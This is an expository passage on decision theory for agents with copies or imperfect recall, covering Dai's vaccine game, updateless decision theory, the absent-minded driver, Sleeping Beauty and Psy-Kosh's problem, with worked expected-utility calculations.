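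Two identical agents in identical rooms run the same function by almost any test, but it is harder to tell whether someone who merely resembles Fiona runs the same function as her. Suppose she plays the prisoner's dilemma against someone who makes the same choice as her 80% of the time. Her utilities are the same whatever the reason for the match, but her choice depends on that reason. If the players match because they run the same procedure with occasional errors, then cooperating is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to her and defecting is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she cooperates. If they match only because they had similar upbringings, she holds fixed the probability c that the other player cooperates, compares 2c − 1 with 2c as Carl does, and defects.

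## Why were copies thought to defeat expected utility?

In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, Eve, Carl and Fiona disagree about which lotteries are on offer, but they rank lotteries the same way. However, some people who worked on such problems thought that an agent with copies could no longer maximise expected utility. They developed this idea mainly on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

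### When the odds depend on the choice

One LessWrong commenter imagined building an AI that maximises utility and can copy itself. The commenter wrote that ordinary probability theory and expected utility would suit an AI that never copied itself, but that the approach "falls apart when you introduce copying". The commenter's reason was that an agent's probability for being at a particular point can depend on the act it is about to choose.

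Suppose Ada wakes in a room with a button. She knows that if the original Ada presses her button, experimenters will wake a clone who doesn't remember the press, in an identical room where the button does nothing. Ada can be certain that she is the original if she is certain that she won't press, but if she is certain that she will, she may be the clone. Her probability of being the original is a self-locating probability, meaning an agent's probability of being one instance, or at one point, rather than another that it can't distinguish from the first. Because this probability depends on whether she expects to press, Ada can't settle it first and then use it to decide.

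The student deciding whether to study also used different probabilities for different acts, and expected utility could be applied there. Ada's case is harder because two instances may perform the act she is evaluating. The commenter made copying precise by letting an agent occupy one of several points in a game without knowing which, and cousin_it (2014) works this out as a branching tree in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*. Chance decides what happens next at some branchings, and the agent decides at others. Points that the agent can't tell apart form a group, and the agent chooses a policy, which gives one instruction for each group. Each policy gives every endpoint of the tree a probability, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

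This model uses expected utility, since a policy's endpoints and their probabilities form a lottery in the ordinary sense, but it never uses the probability of being at one point in a group rather than another. So copying causes trouble when an agent evaluates a single act from an unknown position, but not when it evaluates the policy.

In the comments on cousin_it's post, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant raises a case that looks worse for Independence. Two identical copies in identical situations must each choose A or B, and they win only if they choose differently. If they always choose alike, they lose whether they choose A or B. But if each tosses its own coin, they win half the time. The agent seems to prefer a mixture of A and B to either of them, which the axioms forbid. However, a mixture of "both choose A" and "both choose B" would settle both choices with a single toss, which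 also loses. Two separate tosses give a different lottery, with a 0.5 chance of winning. Garrabrant thinks it is an empirical question whether two copies could randomise separately, and the answer determines which lotteries are available to them.

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* makes the more general claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern maximisation is "basically a restriction of UDT to single player games with perfect recall". UDT is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It selects whole policies, much as cousin_it's model does. Perfect recall means that the player never forgets anything. With several players, or a forgetful one, "you need the full version" of UDT, according to the post.

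An example from the comments on that post shows what the full version would have to add. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two buttons each. They win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. If Alice thinks Bob will press button 2 with probability b, then pressing button 2 is worth 200b to her and pressing button 1 is worth 100 × (1 − b). She should press button 2 only if b is above a third. If Alice and Bob each think the other will press button 2 with probability 0.2, they will both press button 1 and win $100 each without violating any axiom. To win $200 each, they need better expectations about each other, and the theorem, which doesn't mention players or memory, doesn't supply them.

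The post's author was "very unsure about this idea", and *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* lists games between several agents among the areas where UDT has failed to generalise. No one has finished a wider theory that could include the theorem as a special case.

### The vaccine game

The most direct attack on the theorem is *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Dai, 2009), which argues that Independence makes sense only when the probabilities concern what the world is like. In that case, only one possible world is actual, so what the agent would like to happen in one shouldn't depend on what happens in the others. But two locations in the same world are both real, and what happens at one can physically affect the other or change what the agent wants to happen there.

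Dai's example is a game with two vaccines. Experimenters copy the agent while she sleeps, and the original and the clone wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The agent wants at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works. Dai doesn't specify the odds, so suppose that exactly one vaccine works and that it is equally likely to be A or B. Since the original and the clone are exact copies, they press the same button.

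| Button | This copy receives | Chance this copy is immune | The two copies receive | Chance at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 | A and A | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0.5 | B and B | 0.5 |
| C | A or B, equally likely | 0.5 | A and B | 1 |

The agent should obviously press C. But if an outcome describes only what happens to "me", then C is an even mixture of A and B, and the agent is indifferent between those. Independence then requires her to be indifferent between C and A.

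Dai also states the conflict formally, giving the agent some probability of being the original. Under independence, replacing vaccine B with vaccine A in the original's room must be either always an improvement or never one, whatever the clone receives. But it is an improvement if the clone receives B and makes things worse if the clone receives A. A commenter objected that this argument assumes the agent prefers A to B. It doesn't, because the axiom works in both directions, so the two replacements must get the same verdict whether or not she prefers A to B.

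No assignment of utilities to the local outcomes can represent the agent's preference. If one could, the value of a pair of vaccines would be one number for what the original receives plus another for what the clone receives, each already weighted by the probability of being that copy. AA and BB would then have the same total value as AB and BA, because both totals use the same four numbers. But AA and BB each give a 0.5 chance that someone is immune, while AB and BA each make it certain, so the probabilities add up to 1 for the first two pairs and 2 for the other two. The agent's preference for AB and BA violates expected utility as clearly as the usual choices among Allais's tickets do, and she has a better reason for it than most people have for theirs.

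The deflationary view survives because an outcome has to describe everything the agent cares about. This agent cares about both copies, so "I receive vaccine A" isn't an outcome for her. If the outcomes are global, which means they describe what both copies receive, then C is certain to achieve her goal, A and B each have a 0.5 chance, and C maximizes ordinary expected utility. C is also no longer a mixture of A and B, because a mixture would give both copies vaccine A or both vaccine B, never one of each.

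Changing the description of the outcomes to save an axiom can be a cheat, and people suspect that the appeal to regret in Allais's case is one. Dai rejects one such change, in which the agent values "C having been pressed", as too much of a hack. Using global outcomes is not a cheat of this kind, because the goal of getting at least one copy immunised involves both copies from the start, and the local description left one of them out.

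Dai saw that using global outcomes removes the conflict, but thought that the probability of being at a location then had no use. In the comments, cousin_it suggested a version of the game for two strangers in separate rooms, neither of whom knows which room is which. Each has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and both win $100 if they choose different numbers. Both should press the third button, and cousin_it asked what was supposed to be interesting about that. Dai replied that game theory solves the game without using either player's probability of being in a particular room, and asked whether such probabilities mean anything at all.

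Years later, in the same comment thread, Dai accepted that the vaccine game doesn't violate Independence for an agent who follows EDT. Such an agent treats pressing C as strong evidence that the other copy also presses C. Dai had assumed CDT in 2009, and now thought this part of the post was "more of an argument against CDT than against Independence".

Even this seems to underrate CDT. Suppose Carl, who follows it, wants at least one copy to be immune and thinks the other copy is equally likely to press each button. If he presses A, the other copy receives B half the time, so the chance that at least one is immune is 3/4. The chance is the same if he presses B. If he presses C, the two receive different vaccines with probability 2/3, whichever copy he is, and the chance rises to 5/6. If he is sure the other copy will press C, pressing C makes success certain. He would press A or B only if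 he expected the other copy to favour one of them over the other by a large enough margin. For instance, he would press B if he were sure the other copy would press A. Carl misjudges C in Dai's argument because the outcomes there are local, but he can use global outcomes too.

Dai nearly reached this diagnosis seven years before the post. In a mailing list message, Dai (2002) describes two copies of a person, A and B, who choose between option 1 and option 2 on the original person's behalf. Copy A wins that person a good television with option 1 and a worse one with option 2. Copy B wins a stereo with option 1 and the good television with option 2. The person likes the good television best and the stereo least, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions.

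Suppose the good television on its own is worth 10, the worse one 8 and the stereo 6. A copy that thinks it is equally likely to be A or B values option 1 at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 and option 2 at 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so it chooses option 2. If both copies do this, the person ends up with two televisions. Dai wrote that the mistake was to forget game theory. If a copy expects the other to choose option 1, then choosing option 1 gives the person the good television and a stereo for certain, while choosing option 2 gives an even chance of the worse television and a stereo or two good televisions. Option 1 is better in this comparison. The probability of being A is still one half, but it now multiplies the value of everything the person receives.

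### Two presses and one prize

In the vaccine game, the locations interact through what the agent wants. Dai also worried about physical interaction, and a commenter on Dai's post answered that worry with a game in which an agent enters a room twice and presses one of two buttons on each visit. Button X pays $100 with probability p every time. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but only if it hasn't paid already. Experimenters erase her memory between visits, so she can't tell the visits apart and presses the same button both times.

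Pressing X twice is worth 200p dollars on average. Pressing Y twice pays $150 unless both presses fail, so it is worth 150 × (2p − p²) dollars on average. Y is therefore worth 50p × (2 − 3p) dollars more than X, which is positive when p is below 2/3 and negative when it is above. Yet anyone would rather have $150 than $100, so Independence seems to require Y for every p.

The commenter replied that this applies Independence to the wrong lottery. A press of Y has less than a p chance of winning $150, because it may be the second press, and the first may already have taken the prize. The agent is equally likely to be on either visit, so the chance that the prize has gone is p/2. A given press therefore wins $150 with probability p(1 − p/2). If p is 0.8, this is 0.48, so a press of Y is worth $72 and a press of X is worth $80. X is better, and choosing it doesn't violate Independence because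 the two buttons pay with different probabilities.

This reply is right about the game, but it values one press at a time, which relies on the agent caring equally about every dollar. Suppose instead that she owes $150 tonight and has no other use for money. A single $100 from X is worthless to her, but two would pay the debt, so the value of one press depends on the other. With p at 0.8, X pays the debt with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and Y does so with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, so she should press Y. Working out the lottery over her total winnings gives the right answer in both versions, without needing the probability that she is on her first visit.

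The commenter also considered replacing the second visit with a partner who shares the winnings and can agree on a plan beforehand. One of them could then press X and the other Y, which is worth 250p and always beats pressing X twice. At p = 0.8, this plan averages $200, compared with $160 for two presses of X and $144 for two of Y. The forgetful agent would also prefer this plan, but she can't carry it out because she can't tell when to press which button. In his own comments on the post, Vladimir Nesov proposed more generally that whole strategies be compared, with uncertainty about one's location treated as a constraint that forces indistinguishable situations to receive the same act. Such a constraint reduces the set of available lotteries but doesn't change the agent's preferences among them.

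### What self-locating probabilities are for

Part of Dai's argument survives. In the standard procedure, an agent evaluates an act in each situation it might be in and weights the results by probability. If the situations are different places in one world, and the agent cares about the combined result, the act may have no separate value in each situation to weight. Nesov explained why by counting possibilities. Two players with three options each can produce nine joint results. Listing three results for each player separately gives only six. On that shorter list, "the probability of being the first player" has a clear meaning, the total weight on that player's three results, but the list can't express a preference for one combination over another.

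Dai concluded that self-locating probabilities would need some practical meaning within an extended decision theory, and that until they had one, it wouldn't be clear what people were disagreeing about when they argued over, for example, how likely we are to be living in a computer simulation.

These probabilities might still be worth having as beliefs. The usual rule for updating beliefs, conditionalization, sets the new probability of a claim to its old probability conditional on what one has learned. It fails for claims such as "it is Monday", which change from true to false over time. Schwarz and the philosopher Chris Meacham proposed a replacement, and Schwarz showed that under the usual idealised conditions it is the only rule that maximises the expected accuracy of an agent's beliefs. It is also the only one that protects the agent from a series of bets over time that together guarantee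 a loss. These results give standards for self-locating beliefs, but they don't determine how an agent in the vaccine game should use hers.

Whether an agent needs a probability of being the original depends partly on her supposition rule. Eve follows EDT and assumes that both copies press whatever she presses, so the chance that she is the original doesn't affect her expected utilities. Carl may need that probability. If he thinks the other copy is more likely to press A than B, pressing C is more useful if he is the clone, because the clone gets vaccine B. The value he gives C then depends on how likely he is to be the original.

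It matters more to an agent who cares only about this copy. In the vaccine game as described, each of the three buttons gives this copy a 0.5 chance of immunity, so such an agent is rightly indifferent between them. The local outcomes, which describe only this copy, include everything this agent cares about. Dai's puzzle arises only when the agent has a goal for both copies but the outcomes describe just one.

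Now suppose that vaccine A works with probability 0.9 and vaccine B with probability 0.1, independently. The only buttons are C and a new one, D, which gives either copy a third vaccine that works with probability 0.6. If q is the probability of being the original, C gives this copy a chance of immunity of 0.9q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, which is better than 0.6 only if q is above 0.625. If q is one half, a self-interested agent presses D. An agent who wants at least one copy immune presses C whatever q is, because A and B both fail with a probability of only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

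Some commenters on Dai's post doubted that such an agent has well-defined outcomes. One argued that a description of the world is incomplete unless it includes which individual is the agent, and that adding this would remove the problem. Another called this a refusal to answer, because an agent with perfect amnesia can be uncertain which individual it is. Both were partly right, because an outcome can include the fact that I am the original, and the agent can be unsure whether that outcome is the actual one, just as it can be unsure whether it will rain.

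Dai's 2002 message already contains outcomes of this kind. Two prisoners, A and B, each know the rules but have forgotten which of them they are. They get a year each if both cooperate and five years each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three months and the other gets ten years. Dai gives utilities to outcomes such as "I'm A and A gets 1 year and B gets 1 year", and weights the two possible identities equally. A prisoner who expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting, whichever prisoner they are. This reasoning holds the other's choice fixed, as Carl would, whereas Eve would cooperate if she knew the other prisoner was her copy. The lotteries are well defined under both approaches, and the amnesia makes no difference to the dispute between Carl and Eve.

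Self-interest creates a problem for cousin_it's tree, which has one utility at each endpoint. If A defects and B cooperates, the endpoint is the best possible for A and the worst possible for B, so a single number can't represent both prisoners' utilities. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* leaves out the prisoner's dilemma for this reason. One could average the two utilities, and Dai considered something similar, in which a prisoner thinks of herself as both A and B. She would then cooperate, which Dai thought contradicted our intuition about what a self-interested prisoner would do. Dai's later formulation of UDT has no place for "I". Dai had found such terms too hard to think about, but came to suspect that human values contain them and that translating those values into impersonal ones may not be straightforward.

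## What if one choice is carried out at two indistinguishable points?

The case of the agent who pressed a button twice, without remembering the first visit, resembles a better-known one in economics. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area (utility 0), and the second leads home (utility 4). If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (utility 1). The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

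The driver has a kind of imperfect recall that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein call absentmindedness, which means that a single journey can take him through two points he can't tell apart. His memory needn't be at fault, since he might picture every exit perfectly and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth. Isbell, who studied such problems in 1957, thought of an organisation whose agents act at different times on the same instructions. Two copies of one person, acting in turn, would be another example. Unlike the copies in Dai's vaccine game, the driver can physically prevent his second choice from arising by turning off at the first exit.

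### Planning at the bar

At the bar, the driver has one thing to decide, which is the probability p of continuing whenever he sees an exit. He gets home if he continues at the first exit and leaves at the second, which has probability p × (1 − p). He reaches the motel with probability p × p. His expected utility is therefore

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so that is the best choice.

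| Chance of continuing at each exit | Dangerous area (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is an ordinary lottery over three outcomes. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the agent's preferences among such lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the theorem applies to the driver's policies without adjustment.

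### Mixing acts and mixing lotteries

The driver can seem to break the axioms by preferring a mixture to both of the options it mixes. He would rather toss a coin at each exit, which has an expected payoff of 1.25, than always leave, which pays 0, or always continue, which pays 1. Garrabrant's two copies, who do best by tossing separate coins, can seem to break the axioms in the same way.

But tossing a coin at each exit doesn't mix those two lotteries. To mix them, the driver would toss one coin at the bar and follow the result at both exits. He would then end up in the dangerous area half the time and at the motel half the time, for an expected utility of 0.5. He would never get home, because that takes a different act at each exit. With a separate toss at each exit, he gets home on a quarter of his journeys, which is impossible under any mixture of two lotteries that never take him home.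 The independence axiom is about mixtures of lotteries, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens when an agent mixes its acts.

Game theorists call the single toss a mixed strategy and the fresh tosses a behavioural strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, which they credit to Isbell, that fresh tosses can beat every fixed plan only if the agent is absentminded. If no journey takes the agent through two points that it can't tell apart, its expected utility changes linearly with the probability of each act, so it loses nothing by settling on the best one. The driver uses the same p twice on one journey, so his expected utility has a p² term, which makes it peak at a value of p between 0 and 1.

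cousin_it allows the driver fresh tosses by default. In the comments, Garrabrant suggested treating "flip a coin" as a third act alongside leaving and continuing, with chance deciding what follows. Drawn this way, the coin plainly adds a lottery to the driver's options and leaves his ranking of the others alone. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give a practical example. A recommendation system runs on many phones that can't contact the company during the day. The company would learn little if every phone showed the same content, so it wants each phone to randomise separately.

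### Reconsidering at an exit

The difficulty that Piccione and Rubinstein call a paradox starts when the driver sees an exit. Suppose first that he has no coin, so his best plan is to continue. That plan takes him past both exits, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving now would give him an even chance of 0 or 4, which is worth 2, while continuing is worth 1, so he wants to leave. But he then realizes that he would have left at the first exit for the same reason, so this must be the first exit, and he should continue after all. His preferences haven't changed since he was at the bar, and he hasn't learned anything, because he already knew he would reach an exit.

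Giving him a coin doesn't remove the conflict. If he follows the plan p = 2/3, then 900 journeys take him to the first exit 900 times and to the second 600 times. He is therefore at the first exit on 3/5 of the occasions when he sees one. Suppose he keeps that probability and considers a new value of p for this exit and any later one. If this is the first exit, the new value is worth 4p − 3p², and if it is the second, it is worth 4 − 3p. His expected utility is

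3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. So he now wants to continue only half as often as he planned. But if he did that at both exits, his journeys would be worth 1 on average, no more than if he always continued.

The calculation goes wrong because the 3/5 depends on how often he continues at the first exit. If he continues there a third of the time, he is at the first exit on 3/4 of the occasions when he sees one. By keeping 3/5, he assumes that he will follow his new choice at a later exit but did not make it at an earlier one. That could be true in some situations. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, imagine a program that tells the driver what to do at each exit and also lets him replace it, for the rest of the journey, with a fixed probability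 p of continuing. If he gets this offer on only one occasion, picked at random from all those on which he sees an exit, he should accept it and choose 1/3. If he gets it at every exit, he will already have accepted it at the first. The only value he would never want to replace is p = 4/9, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations at the bar differ from those at the exits, but deny that this is inconsistent. As Piccione and Rubinstein report their view, a driver at one exit can control only what he does there, but he knows that whatever reasoning persuades him there will also persuade him at the other exit. So he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given and check whether he has any reason to act differently at this one.

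If the driver plans to continue with probability p = 2/3 at each exit, he has no reason to change his plan when he reaches one. At the first exit, leaving is worth 0 and continuing is worth 2, because he will then leave at the second exit a third of the time. At the second exit, leaving is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1. He is at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5, so continuing instead of leaving has an expected gain of 6/5 and an expected loss of 6/5. As lotteries, continuing gives him a 1/5 chance of home and a 4/5 chance of the motel, and leaving gives him a 2/5 chance of home and a 3/5 chance of the dangerous area. Each is worth 8/5, so an agent who obeys the axioms is indifferent between them.

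No other value of p produces a tie. If he had planned to continue half the time, he would be at the first exit with probability 2/3, where continuing would gain 2.5, and he would want to continue more often. A tie supports his plan only weakly, because he would be equally content to leave for certain, and if he did that at every exit he would always end up in the dangerous area. The 2/3 in his plan has to come from the bar or from a calculation like the one he made there. A LessWrong post with the same title, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why Aumann and his co-authors didn't simply tell the driver to remember his plan, or work it out again, and follow it. It also points out that their test gives no answer if he has no coin, because a driver who expects to continue at the other exit prefers to leave at this one, and a driver who expects to leave at the other prefers to continue.

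Another respondent, Gilboa, treated the driver as two agents who are equally likely to act first. Their game has one symmetric solution, in which each continues with probability 2/3. Another solution, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues, is worth 2 on average, but the driver can't use it because he can't tell which agent he is.

### Why the journey looks better from the exit

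The driver values his plan at 4/3 when he is at the bar, but at 8/5 when he is at an exit. Grove and Halpern noted that he would therefore consider 4/3 a fair trade for giving up the journey while at the bar, but would refuse it at an exit.

Both figures are correct, but one is an average per journey and the other is an average per occasion at an exit. Of 900 journeys, 300 end in the dangerous area, 200 at home and 400 at the motel, for a total utility of 1,200, or 4/3 per journey. On those journeys the driver reaches an exit 1,500 times. Each journey that ends at home or the motel includes two of those occasions, so its utility is counted twice, and the total becomes 2,400, or 8/5 per occasion. The average per occasion is higher because the better journeys reach more exits.

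*The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, describes a passenger for whom the difference affects what she should buy. A $30 ticket pays $100 if her journey ends at C, which happens a quarter of the time. At the start the ticket is worth $25, so she should refuse it. Later, sellers offer it at one junction on half of her journeys and at two junctions on the other half, and she can't tell the junctions apart. If she always buys, she loses $30 half the time, loses $60 a quarter of the time and gains $140 a quarter of the time. Her average gain is $5, so she should buy. The offer at the junctions is in effect a different lottery, because it gives her two tickets on the journeys where a ticket has a good chance of winning.

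### Matching beliefs to suppositions

Aumann and his co-authors have the driver reason like Carl, who holds fixed whatever his act doesn't cause. Eve would treat her choice at this exit as evidence that she makes the same choice at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein raise this point against their critics, asking what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that changing his act now is no evidence about what he will do when identical circumstances recur.

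If Eve is the driver, she has to let both choices change, including one she may already have made. The probability of being at the first exit is 1/(1 + p), so it changes too, and her expected utility becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is highest when p is about 0.53. A journey under that policy is worth about 1.28, again less than 4/3. A commenter on the LessWrong post explained that the formula counts a journey twice if it reaches both exits, although the journey pays only once.

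Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend 0.53 as the right answer. They argue that only a driver who follows it is safe from a series of bets that guarantees a loss. But such a driver does worse per journey, on average, than one who sticks to 2/3.

Eve could instead give each journey the probability it had at the bar and split that probability equally between the exits the journey reaches. With p = 2/3, a third of journeys reach only the first exit and the rest reach both, so the first exit gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 instead of 3/5. The same two methods appear in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between wakings. Each time she wakes, she has to say how probable heads is. Thirders count wakings and answer 1/3, while halfers count runs of the experiment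 and answer 1/2.

The table shows the value of p that each combination leads to. Carl's is the only value at which continuing and leaving tie, and Eve's is the value with the highest expected utility.

| | Thirder beliefs | Halfer beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Carl holds the other exit fixed | 2/3 | 0.74 |
| Eve lets both exits change | 0.53 | 2/3 |

With halfer beliefs and a plan of 2/3, Carl values continuing at 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and leaving at 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, so he abandons the plan. Eve does better with halfer beliefs because every journey passes at least one exit, so seeing an exit doesn't change the probabilities she gave whole journeys at the bar. She still maximises 4p − 3p².

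Eve does have to work with whole journeys. Another commenter multiplied the halfer probability of being at each exit by the usual value of being there and got 0.58. But for a halfer, being at the first exit is evidence that the journey will end there. With p = 2/3, half of the probability that Eve gives to being at the first exit belongs to journeys that end there.

The two successful combinations each count every choice once. A thirder counts a journey past both exits twice, which suits Carl because he considers the effect of one choice at a time. Eve considers both choices together, so she needs to count the journey once. Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of the result for Carl. The expected utility of an act at one of the indistinguishable points, multiplied by the expected number of visits to such points, equals the rate at which the policy's expected utility changes as that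 act becomes slightly more likely. For the driver, continuing beats leaving by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), and he can expect to see 1 + p exits. The product is 4 − 6p, the slope of the curve he maximised at the bar.

Tewolde and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, along with Piccione and Rubinstein's work, with showing that the best policy always passes Eve's test with halfer beliefs, and that any policy that passes her test also passes Carl's with thirder beliefs. But a policy can pass Eve's test without being the best, and can pass Carl's without passing Eve's. In one example, an agent can go left, centre or right at a fork, and may come to the same fork twice without knowing it. Going left, then right, and then choosing X at a later point that looks different yields 5. Going right the first time and then choosing Y yields 1, and everything else yields nothing.

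An agent who plans to go centre and choose X gets nothing. Carl sees no reason to change this plan, because no single change would help. Eve would switch to going left or right with equal probability, which is the best policy and is worth 5/4. But if Eve starts with a plan to go right and choose Y, which is worth 1, she keeps it, because she considers the fork and the later choice separately and neither change helps without the other. Someone choosing a whole policy would consider both changes together.

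In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) concludes that nobody can infer either an agent's self-locating probabilities or its decision theory from its acts alone. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and that she cares about her total winnings. If she reasons like Carl and has thirder beliefs, she expects to gain 2/3 × 40 − 1/3 × 60, or about 7 cents, from this purchase. If she reasons like Eve and has halfer beliefs, she knows that buying now means buying at every waking, so she expects to gain 1/2 × 80 − 1/2 × 60 = 10 cents from the whole experiment. Both buy, and both would pay up to about 67 cents. Carl with halfer beliefs would pay up to 50 cents, and Eve with thirder beliefs would pay up to 80.

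Carl and Eve can therefore agree about every such purchase while disagreeing about the probability of tails and about what their acts are evidence for. The deflationary view has to allow for this. At an indistinguishable point, an agent needs both a supposition rule and a self-locating probability to assign a lottery to an act, and it can't choose one without considering the other, though the ranking of the lotteries stays the same throughout.

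Piccione and Rubinstein also mention a more drastic solution, giving up maximising expected utility at points whose probabilities depend on what the agent does there. They note that Savage's theory requires states that don't depend on the agent's act, and "I am at the second exit" is not such a state. A driver who adopted this solution would stop maximising expected utility at the exits, but he could still use it to rank his policies at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about how to resolve the paradox.

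### Psy-Kosh's problem

A LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh devised a version with ten people, none of whom forgets anything or has a copy. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads she picks one person at random to be a decider, and on tails she picks nine. Each decider learns that she is one, but not how many others there are, and says yes or no. If all the deciders say yes, a charity receives $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say no, it receives $700 either way. If they disagree, it receives nothing. All ten people want the charity to get as much as possible on average.

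Before the toss, a policy of saying yes is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550, and a policy of saying no is worth $700. So the ten agree to say no. Then Ada learns that she is a decider. She had a 0.9 chance of being one on tails and a 0.1 chance on heads, so her probability of tails rises to 0.9. Saying yes now seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, and saying no is still worth $700. Every decider has the same reason to break the agreement.

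Ada's 0.9 is a correct, ordinary conditional probability. In 20 typical runs of the experiment, 10 land heads, with 10 deciders in total, and 10 land tails, with 90. But $910 is an average over deciders, and on tails nine of them count the same $1,000. If they all say yes, the charity gets an average of $550 per run. Treating $910 as the charity's expected payment resembles the driver's double counting, though here nobody is uncertain who or where she is.

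If Ada reasons like Carl, her decision depends on what she expects from the others. If she expects them to keep the agreement, saying yes is worth only 0.1 × 100 = $10, because on tails she would cause a disagreement, so she says no. If she expects them to break it, saying no is worth 0.1 × 700 = $70 and saying yes is worth $910, so she says yes. Both policies therefore pass Carl's test, including the worse one.

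If Ada reasons like Eve and is sure that the other deciders will answer as she does, she compares $910 with $700 and says yes. Halfer beliefs solved this problem for Eve on the highway, but Ada can't use them, because to keep the probability of tails at one half she would have to ignore the fact that the experimenter picked her in particular, which was more likely on tails. Armstrong notes that an agent's decision also depends on how much responsibility she takes for a joint choice. If Ada credits herself with a ninth of the result when there are nine deciders, yes is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. She then says no, and the two values are in the same proportion as $550 and $700.

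cousin_it solves the problem by treating the ten people as a single forgetful player who faces the same choice at several points. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, likewise count team games as examples of imperfect recall. For this single player, yes is an even chance of $1,000 or $100 and no is a certain $700. The player says no, without using the 0.9 at all.

### What choosing whole policies assumes

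Choosing whole policies gives the driver 2/3 and Psy-Kosh's deciders $700, but it still needs a supposition rule. Valuing a policy of saying yes at $550 requires supposing that every decider says yes. At the bar, Carl can likewise suppose that he acts the same way at both exits, because his plan will cause what he does at each, but at an exit he no longer has that reason. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Aumann and his co-authors add that the driver can coordinate his choices only before he sets out. A driver who had never made a plan could still work out at an exit which plan would have been best, but that wouldn't settle whether he had reason to follow it.

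The method also needs a single set of utilities. Psy-Kosh's ten people share one because they all want the same thing, but Dai's selfish prisoners don't, so they would need a solution of the kind used in games. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) take the approach of holding one's other choices fixed and extend it to games with several players. They prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind.

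The best policy may be hard to compute even for a single player. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. It is easier to look for a policy that passes Carl's test, because the agent can start anywhere and keep making small improvements. But the search may stop at a poor policy, such as always going centre at the fork.

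Someone has to draw the tree of possible events and decide which points belong together. cousin_it says that his model can't represent problems in which the agent is uncertain about the result of a calculation. If a bet depends on a distant digit of pi, for instance, one of the two branches is mathematically impossible. A commenter replied that such a tree can be drawn and that its best policy is then uncontroversial, but conceded that the tree itself gives no reason for drawing it one way rather than another. The same question arises when Fiona faces someone who usually chooses as she does. She can't use the tree's best policy to decide whether their choices belong in one group, because she has to settle the grouping before she has a tree to solve.

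## Do later theorems settle which probabilities to use?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from lotteries whose probabilities are already given. Several later theorems, which decision theorists call representation theorems, start only from an agent's preferences among acts, or among things that might be true. If those preferences obey certain axioms, they fit an expected utility formula for some choice of both probabilities and utilities. Since these theorems yield probabilities as well as utilities, one of them might determine which lottery an act amounts to.

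### Savage's states

Savage, in the best known of these theorems, treats an act as a function from states to outcomes, which means that the act assigns an outcome to each state. Leaving an umbrella at home, for example, assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with both hands free" to no rain. An agent's preferences among such functions show how probable she finds the states. If she would rather have a prize in the event of rain than the same prize in the event of no rain, she thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms ranks acts by

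EU(a) = P(s₁) × u(a in s₁) + P(s₂) × u(a in s₂) + …

Here the s's are the states, and "a in s₁" is the outcome that act a assigns to the first state. Each state has one probability, which the formula uses for every act.

The answer can therefore depend on which states the agent lists. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can list the states as "the box is full" and "the box is empty", or as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong".

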